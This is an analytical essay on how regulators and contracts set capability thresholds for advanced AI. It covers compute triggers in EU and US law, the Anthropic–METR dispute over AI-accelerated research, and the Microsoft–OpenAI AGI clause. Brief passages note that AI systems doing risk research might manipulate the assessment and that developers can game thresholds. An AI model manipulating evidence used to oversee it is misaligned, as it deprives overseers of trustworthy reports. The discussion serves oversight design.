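If a miss would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the regulator should act when the probability that the system is dangerous exceeds 10%. If the two would do equal harm, the threshold is 50%. If banning a harmless system would do four times as much harm as a miss, the threshold for a ban is 80%.

Suppose the regulator's probability is 32%, the invented figure that the hospital reached by combining two conflicting placements. (The hospital's claim was about paperwork, so a real regulator would need a separate estimate.) A probability of 32% justifies a light reporting duty with a threshold of 10%, but not a measure with a threshold of 50%, let alone the ban.

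The loss from a miss is the harm that the duty would have prevented, which may be much less than the harm the system could do. Suppose a dangerous system would cause damage of 1,000, and testing costs 10 and prevents the damage one time in ten. Testing a dangerous system then saves 100 on average, so the loss from a miss is 90 after subtracting the cost of the test, and the threshold is 10%. If testing worked only one time in fifty, it would save 20, the loss from a miss would be 10, and the threshold would be 50%. People who argue for a duty by describing a catastrophe often don't account for how likely the duty is to prevent it.

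The threshold for imposing a duty is lower if the duty can be reversed. A duty that costs 4 a year costs 20 over five years, but only 2 if a review lifts it from harmless systems after six months. If a miss costs 18, the threshold falls from about 53% to 10%.

The regulator can also work out in advance whether a placement could change the decision. The hospital started at 30% and ended at 32%, so a regulator in the same position would have imposed the reporting duty before seeing either placement. From 30%, only a likelihood ratio above about 2.3 would justify the measure with a 50% threshold, and only one below about 0.26 would justify dropping the reporting duty. If no plausible result falls outside that range, the regulator doesn't need to commission the assessment for this decision.

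### What the laws count

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have based their triggers mainly on how much computation a developer uses to train a model.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those with high-impact capabilities. Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because the comparison is with other models rather than people, the standard rises as AI improves. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

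A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore use about 9 × 10^24 operations on 15 trillion tokens, just under the threshold, and about 1.02 × 10^25 on 17 trillion, just over it.

Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

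The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the computation, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's reach among businesses, and the number of registered users. The benchmark item covers autonomy, the ability to learn new tasks, and the tools a model can use. This is close to a capability profile, and the annex gives no weights for combining it into a total.

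California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on developers whose annual revenue, including affiliates, exceeds $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The framework must include the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a developer breaks its own framework, so California can enforce capability thresholds that the companies chose. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same computation and revenue figures, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

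Training computation is a convenient trigger because developers plan it before training starts and can check it against their records. It is a much poorer guide to what the finished system can do. For example, changing the harness greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score with no extra training. A computation threshold is good for deciding which developers must look for dangers, but finding those dangers still requires testing the system.

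None of these three laws makes a duty depend on AGI or superintelligence, although the terms have begun to appear in American legislation. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 ordered the Pentagon to set up a committee to study, among other things, technologies that could lead to AGI. That provision places no duty on AI developers.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines artificial superintelligence. A system would have to work autonomously for long periods toward broad goals, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. "Most domains" is about as vague as the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's Charter, and without further rules, nobody could test what a system might be able to do. But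 the bill would require developers to submit systems for evaluation starting at 10^26 operations, so they couldn't avoid evaluation by arguing about the definition.

### The OECD's nine scales

Governments that want to describe abilities rather than count operations can use the AI Capability Indicators, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published as a beta version in June 2025. The OECD wrote them for policymakers who need to know what AI means for schools and jobs. They rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine scales, where 5 is roughly equivalent to full human ability:

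| Rating of leading AI in late 2024 | Scales |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence |

The OECD doesn't add the ratings into a total, so the result is a capability profile.

These ratings describe systems from two years ago, so nobody should use them to judge GPT-6 Astra. Even with new ratings, the scales would be hard to use as legal triggers. With only five levels, they are coarse, and experts have to decide which description fits best, so a developer near a boundary could easily find an expert who disagreed with its rating. No scale covers hacking or biological weapons. A regulator could use the indicators to choose which jobs or services to examine, then write a separate test for the danger.

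### Anthropic's threshold and METR's estimate

A 2026 dispute shows how two assessors can disagree over the same threshold. The threshold, which concerns AI that automates AI research, comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary document that pairs dangerous capabilities with safety measures. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation causes "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress.

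The dispute was about the acceleration criterion. For it to be met, Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities improving at twice both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

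Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computation and efficiency together normally improve 9-fold in a year, so at double the rate they would improve 81-fold.

Doubling the pace of AI progress, which is Anthropic's trigger, is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that it would require researchers' labor to speed up about tenfold. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better software, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double progress by itself. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If that matters as much as their labor, the labor would have to speed up by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. Cotra goes above this range because discoveries get harder as researchers use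 up the easy ones. The figure is very uncertain, but a rule that triggered when researchers worked twice as fast would clearly take effect much earlier than Anthropic's.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had sped up its research a lot, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

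METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

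Those opinions are compatible. Somebody who thinks a claim has a 40% chance of being true can call it plausible and still lean against it. Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how likely the doubling must be, so two people who both estimate 40% could give opposite verdicts if one requires 50% and the other 10%.

METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November. Its staff had spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a ratio of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

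The public part of the evidence comes mostly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In METR's main analysis, scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If that is a 95% interval and 1.9 is the median, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true ratio is at least 2. But the interval leaves out uncertainty about the method. Changing the assumptions about task difficulty gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that including other laboratories' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

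METR also used a fixed period as its baseline, while the policy requires progress to be double the fastest pace sustained over an extended period without much help from AI. Progress was fairly slow for part of the period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't part of the study, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold anyway. That may well be right, but the published index results don't establish it.

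Readers can't check the rest of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers accelerate. METR's conclusions still deserve weight because it kept control of them and could point out where redactions mattered. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) adds that METR accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

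On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to meet the threshold by itself. Both statements can be true, because the filing is about where Anthropic's research is heading and the earlier statement is about a single model.

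A good reason to let expectations count is that by the time benchmark scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is finished. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic admitted that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterward. A rule that relied on observations would probably have triggered too late as well.

The drawback is that outsiders have to trust a forecast they can't see. Zinner points out that the filing omits the names of the future models, how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and any date. Forecasts for future models were also among the material METR couldn't discuss. EU developers must also give notice based on what they expect, but they are predicting their own computation, which they have already planned and budgeted for. Predicting how fast AI will improve AI is far harder, so a regulator who accepts such forecasts should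 require developers to submit them, with dates and probabilities, so that an independent body can later score them.

Crossing the threshold didn't commit Anthropic to stop training. Its plans at this level include logging all critical AI development, researching better security, testing its models' alignment more systematically, and publishing risk reports that outsiders review. It also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Logging and outside review are much less burdensome than a pause, so the decision rule would justify them at a fairly low probability. There is little reason to make them depend on whether the ratio was 1.97 or 2.03. Anthropic suggests that it might be sensible to attach less demanding measures to earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds.

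### One public level or several thresholds

The Anthropic dispute makes a single public level look attractive, because nobody would have to wait months while two teams argued about whether a doubling was plausible. If a law imposed a set of duties whenever a named body placed a system at Level 3, developers could plan for those duties, the public would know when they applied, and a company couldn't claim after an accident to have understood the rule differently.

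But most of these advantages come from having a fixed test, a named judge and a published answer, and a narrow threshold can have all three. "Completes at least half of these 40 hacking tasks in this harness" is as clear as "Level 3" and probably faster to check, because a general level requires testing many other abilities. Morris and colleagues' ladder doesn't specify which tasks to use, so a law that cited it would need a long annex to be clear.

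Using a single level also sets one threshold for duties that need different ones. If reporting is justified at 10% and a ban at 80%, a single trigger will require reporting too late or impose the ban too early. It can also miss a system that is dangerous because of one strong ability.

Anthropic's policy has separate thresholds for helping people make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, for designing new ones, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. The levels of these risks don't all change together. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" that month but kept its automated research rating at "low", with less confidence than before.

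Several thresholds create more false alarms than one. If five independent tests each have a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless system, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will. This is tolerable if each alarm triggers only the duty tied to that test. A single level would produce fewer mistakes, but each mistake would impose or remove every duty at once.

The stronger objection to specific thresholds is that regulators can only write them for dangers they have thought of, so a broad measure is useful as a backstop. A regulator could use computation to decide who must report and test, use specific thresholds for the expensive duties, and treat an unexpected jump in general capability as a reason to look for dangers that the tests don't cover. The regulator could then open an investigation because of an AGI placement, but couldn't impose a ban on that basis.

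### Gaming, appeals and changes to the rule

Any fixed line gives developers a reason to stop just short of it. A developer could train a 100-billion-parameter model on 16 trillion tokens using 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's line of 10^25. The Commission's power to designate models below the line partly addresses this, because developers can't be sure that staying under it will avoid designation.

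Developers can also keep their best model private. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that adding recent internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9. If a rule covered only released models, a company could delay crossing a threshold by delaying a release while its researchers used the new model. Triggers for automated research therefore have to cover internal use.

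A company that sets its own thresholds, as under SB 53, can set them too high. Outside reviewers can object only if they have enough data. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey included too few people and asked questions that were too coarse. Anthropic has since proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This access would probably do more to prevent gaming than the new measures, because a company that only publishes numbers still controls how they are calculated.

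AI systems may eventually interfere with the evidence. Anthropic's policy warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, reviewers should consider whether those systems have manipulated it. A regulator could keep some tests and their scoring entirely outside the developer's systems.

Appeals matter because even a good test will sometimes be wrong. In the EU, a developer must wait six months after a designation before asking the Commission to reassess it. That wait is bearable for a reporting duty, but a six-month ban on a small company's only product could destroy the company. The decision rule suggests keeping light duties in force during an appeal and hearing appeals against heavy ones within days or weeks.

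People who think a regulator has missed a dangerous system also need a way to appeal. The AI Act lets a panel of independent scientists send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model, which can lead to a designation. METR had no comparable power over Anthropic. It could publish its view that the threshold might have been crossed, but Anthropic still made the determination.

Rules also have to change as AI does. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists a new threshold for automated research among the changes. Frequent revision lets a company fix a bad threshold quickly, but it also lets the company move a threshold it is about to cross. Governments revise rules more slowly. The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure without a new act. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the state's definitions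 each year from 2027, but the legislature will decide whether to adopt them.

A regulator can allow revisions to the rule without inviting abuse by judging each model under the version in force when its testing began. Whenever the rule changes, the regulator should also publish whether recent systems meet the threshold under both the old and new versions. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the developer and the regulator would then have to explain why the duty should no longer apply.

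## Writing a contract that depends on AGI

A regulator can amend a bad rule without asking the companies it covers, but changing a bad contract requires the consent of the other side, which may be profiting from the mistake. The parties can agree on a test for AGI more easily before they know whom the result will favor. Microsoft and OpenAI didn't publish such a test, and they rewrote their agreement several times between 2019 and 2026.

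### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause

In July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft would invest $1 billion and become its preferred partner for selling "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Greg Brockman, who wrote the announcement, described an AGI as a system that could master a field as well as a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. OpenAI's Charter uses a different definition, based on paid work. Brockman didn't specify a test for AGI or who would judge whether it had been reached. He also told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology", so at first OpenAI may not have needed a finding of AGI to withhold a technology.

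The verdict mattered more as the deal grew. Microsoft eventually put in $13 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation*, report that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 unless OpenAI's board decided that its AI could outsmart humans. An early verdict would have let OpenAI cut off its largest backer, but OpenAI had a reason to wait because it depended on Microsoft's money and computers.

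A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report by The Information, a news site that had seen documents OpenAI gave to investors. According to these documents, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft, since OpenAI couldn't cut it off until the technology could at least earn enough to pay Microsoft's full return. But judging an ability to generate profits requires a forecast, which an accountant can't check the way they can check past profits. TechRadar's *Microsoft says ‘once AGI is declared by OpenAI’ it will be verified* describes the clause before October 2025 as one that OpenAI alone could trigger, so OpenAI apparently still decided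 whether it had achieved AGI.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The companies didn't disclose the panel's members, its criteria or the definition it would apply, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out. The announcement does list what depended on the verdict. The table compares those terms with the ones that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April 2026:

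| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's license for models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
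| Computing limits if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI | Until AGI is declared | Not mentioned |

Under the October terms, OpenAI gained most from an early verdict. Reuters reports that OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue. If that revenue were $36 billion a year (an invented figure), OpenAI would owe Microsoft another $600 million for every month the panel took. Microsoft gained from delay, except that a declaration would have lifted the computing limits on its own AGI work. Microsoft couldn't start the process, because the panel's job was to check a declaration by OpenAI.

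In February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and partners, the two companies confirmed in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They didn't give the definition. If it was still the reported profit test, the panel would have spent its time on financial forecasts and had little use for reasoning tests.

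Two months later the companies switched to fixed dates. The April announcement says that OpenAI's payments will continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the same interpretation and adds that the share stays at 20%. Under the published terms, nobody has to judge whether AGI has been reached, and neither company gains from an early or late verdict. The announcement doesn't mention the research methods, so some AGI wording could survive in the terms that cover them, but Brockman's later remarks make this unlikely.

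### The same clause in September 2026

The companies never had to apply the older terms to GPT-6 Astra, so this part is analysis based on what is public about those terms. Brockman and Forrester said at the time that AGI had arrived, but ARC Prize declined to say so.

When the decision belonged to OpenAI's board, none of these verdicts would have triggered the clause by itself. Brockman was giving a personal opinion, and Axios quotes him as saying only that the arrival of AGI "might be about this model". If the board had voted that Astra was AGI, Microsoft could have cited ARC Prize against the decision and OpenAI could have cited Forrester for it, but a court would have had to decide what "AGI" meant in the contract. OpenAI would have had a decent argument under Brockman's 2019 description, because Astra does expert-level work in more fields than any one person, but a weaker one under the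 Charter. Tech Trenches, a newsletter, notes that OpenAI's launch materials left out GDPval, the company's own test of professional work.

Under the profit test, all three verdicts would have been irrelevant. The parties would have argued about whether Astra could generate $100 billion, and over what period. A model that made $10 billion a year would need ten years, and companies usually replace their models long before that. OpenAI could have replied that "systems" included Astra's successors, in which case the clause would have depended on models that didn't exist yet.

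Under the October 2025 terms, nothing would have happened unless OpenAI formally declared AGI. The panel could then have read the opinions of Forrester and ARC Prize, but would not have had to follow them. Its decision would have depended on a definition that outsiders hadn't seen. OpenAI would have kept owing Microsoft a fifth of its revenue while the panel deliberated, so Microsoft would have had little reason to hurry.

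As far as the companies have made public, the verdicts changed nothing under the April 2026 terms. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler quotes Frederic Lardinois's New Stack report on the launch briefing. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A year earlier, listeners could have suspected him of trying to end the payments to Microsoft. By September he no longer had that motive, but he had also lost a good reason to choose his words carefully.

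### AGI in Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, asked a court to decide whether a model was AGI. In his first complaint, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, he argued in 2024 that GPT-4 "is an AGI algorithm" and so fell outside the exclusive license that Microsoft had held since September 2020. Musk withdrew that suit in June 2024 and filed another in August, according to Fortune (2025). In a later version of the complaint, reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, he asked the court to declare the license void or, if it was valid, to rule that GPT-4, GPT-4T, GPT-4o and OpenAI's next models were AGI and that the license didn't cover them. The defendants denied that the models were AGI.

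The case ended without an answer. By the trial in spring 2026, it was about whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. The Information reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors "this isn't a technical case" and stopped both sides from detailing the risks of AGI. Brockman still testified that OpenAI was 80% of the way to AGI, according to techyes' *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*. About four months later, he thought AGI had arrived.

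On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). She dismissed the claims from the bench, including one that Microsoft had aided the breach (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The jurors never considered the substance of the case, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk's legal war with OpenAI ends in utter defeat*. Musk said on X that he would appeal (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

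The case therefore sets no precedent for what "AGI" means in a contract. It shows that a court may decide a dispute on a simpler ground, such as a missed deadline, without defining the term. The verdict also came 27 months after the first complaint. If Musk had won a ruling that GPT-4 was AGI, it would have come after OpenAI had released several generations of better models and the companies had ended Microsoft's exclusivity.

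### Does a vague trigger help?

Companies may want an AGI clause because they disagree about when AGI will arrive. Suppose a developer agrees to pay an investor $5 billion a year until AGI. The developer expects AGI in three years, so it expects to pay $15 billion. The investor expects AGI in ten years, so it expects to receive $50 billion. Both prefer this to a fixed six-year term costing $30 billion. Similarly, when a biotech company and a buyer can't agree on what an experimental drug is worth, they make part of the price depend on whether the drug succeeds.

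A contract that depends on AGI is a bet, so both sides need to have the same event in mind. Microsoft and OpenAI may have had different ones. Reuters reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it hadn't changed the world much. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has dismissed AGI claims as benchmark hacking and would look instead for something like 10% growth in the world economy. By those standards, one side could have thought it had already won while the other thought the outcome was decades away.

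The case for a vague trigger is that the parties can fix it later, when they know more. Nobody in 2019 could have written a good test for a system like Astra. A contract from that period might have used something like the pronoun puzzles and video game in Metaculus's easier AGI question. Vagueness may also have encouraged the two companies to compromise, because neither could be sure of winning in court. They did so in October 2025 and again in April 2026, without suing each other.

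Reuters argued the opposite before the April terms, saying that the large sums and unclear wording made a contractual dispute "almost inevitable". It compared the clause to early catastrophe bonds, which pay an insurer after a disaster such as a hurricane. Vague terms in one led to a five-year legal fight after a 2008 storm. Newer bonds tend to use triggers that anyone can observe, such as wind speed at a named place.

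The lawsuit that Reuters expected never came, though the companies may have been lucky with the timing. They removed the trigger 129 days before Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". They were also unusually dependent on each other, since Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI and supplied much of its computing power. A small supplier with a vague clause and a much richer customer would have less to bargain with and might not be able to afford five years in court. Parties to a contract can get most of the benefit of vagueness by writing a clear trigger and meeting every year to discuss changing it, with the existing trigger staying in force unless they agree on a change.

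### Choosing a trigger

A contract can be made clearer by naming a scheme and its version, but the scheme may become outdated or leave out an important detail. Suppose a contract signed in March 2026 ended OpenAI's payments once one of its models scored 80% on ARC-AGI-3. Leading models scored below 1% at the time, so 80% might have seemed years away. Six months later, Astra passed 80% with an adapter but not in the standard harness, so the parties would have been arguing about which score counted.

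A panel can handle surprises like that because its members can decide whether an adapter is fair. But if the contract doesn't define AGI, the parties will argue about who sits on the panel instead of about the definition. If each side appoints one member and those two choose a third, the third will often decide the outcome. The contract should name the members or an outside body that appoints them, set a written standard and a deadline, and specify what happens if the panel misses the deadline. It should also specify whether members vote on each condition or only on the conclusion, since the two methods can give opposite results.

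A financial proxy such as profit can be checked against the audited accounts that companies already produce. But profit depends on much more than what an AI system can do. If three companies released equally good AGIs, competition could push prices so low that none of them made $100 billion. A system well short of AGI could make that much if it had no competitors. The developer could also raise this year's profit by putting off a large training run, or lower it by starting one early. Any financial test should cover profits already made over a stated period.

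Requiring a system to pass several tests makes it less likely that one bad test will trigger the clause by mistake, but it also gives the clause more ways to fail. If each of three tests independently has a 10% chance of becoming unusable during the contract, there is about a 27% chance that at least one will. Without a rule for replacing that test, the trigger could then never be met. Requiring only one of several events has the opposite effect, because the least demanding one tends to trigger the clause. According to Reuters, a large Amazon investment in OpenAI may reportedly depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. A public listing is easy to verify, and if it comes first, nobody will have to decide whether OpenAI has achieved AGI.

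A fixed date avoids all of these arguments, which is presumably why Microsoft and OpenAI ended up with one. But the contract then no longer adjusts to what happens. If a system arrives in 2027 that makes OpenAI's current business obsolete, OpenAI will still owe the revenue share through 2030, unless it reaches the cap first. That may be acceptable, but it gives up the bet that made an AGI clause attractive. A date also works well as a backstop. The October 2025 terms used one for rights to research methods, so a deadlocked panel could have extended those rights only until 2030.

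Payments for an experimental drug often depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves it by a certain date, and the agency makes that decision independently of the contract. No comparable body certifies AGI, so a contract that depends on AGI has to appoint someone to decide whether it has been achieved.

A precise trigger can miss the event it was meant to cover. A catastrophe bond with a wind-speed trigger won't pay if a slow storm floods a city without reaching that speed. Insurers accept some of this risk in return for quick payment and fewer lawsuits. Parties to an AI contract should likewise expect a precise test to be met at some point when one of them doesn't believe AGI has arrived.

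### A sample clause

Here is a clause for a developer that pays an investor a share of its revenue until AGI. The numbers are only examples, and a lawyer would need to adapt the clause.

1. The payments end when Laboratory X certifies that one of the developer's models has passed the test. No other statement about AGI, by anyone, affects this agreement.
2. The test is the ten-domain score in *A Definition of AGI*, as published in 2025, using the questions and marking rules in Annex A. To pass, a model needs at least 90 points out of 100, and at least 5 out of 10 in every domain.
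3. The model runs with features and settings that any paying customer can use. Nobody may add software written for the test.
4. Each party may request one test a year. The laboratory runs it three times, publishes all the results and uses the average. The parties split the cost.
5. If the average total is between 87 and 93, Laboratory Y runs the test three more times, and the average of all six runs decides.
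6. If no model has passed by 31 December 2031, the payments end on that day.
7. If the questions leak, or a laboratory can't do its job, the parties have 60 days to agree on a replacement. If they fail, Arbitrator Z chooses one from the list in Annex B. Until then, the payments go into an account that neither party can touch, and the arbitrator decides who receives them.

The first item is meant to keep Brockman, Forrester and ARC Prize out of the dispute. If this clause had covered Astra, OpenAI could have requested a test on launch day. The result might have depended on long-term memory storage, because a model must meet the minimum in every domain to pass. Under the third item, a model can use a memory feature that OpenAI sells to everyone, but not one built for the test.

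The tie-break makes a lucky pass less likely. Suppose each run has a random error of 3 points, and the developer submits five models over five years, each with a true score of 87. Leaving the domain minimum aside, an average of three runs would wrongly pass each model about 4% of the time, and the chance of at least one wrongly passing would be about 19%. With the second laboratory, that chance falls below 4%. This assumes the errors are independent. If Annex A contains questions the models have already seen, both laboratories will give scores that are too high.

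The clause suits this deal because the developer saves money by passing, so it will want to submit its best model. But in a license like Microsoft's before October 2025, the investor loses access when AGI arrives. A developer that wanted to keep that investor's support could delay the verdict by using its best model internally and selling a weaker one. The test in such a contract would also have to cover unreleased models, and the laboratory would need a right to examine them.
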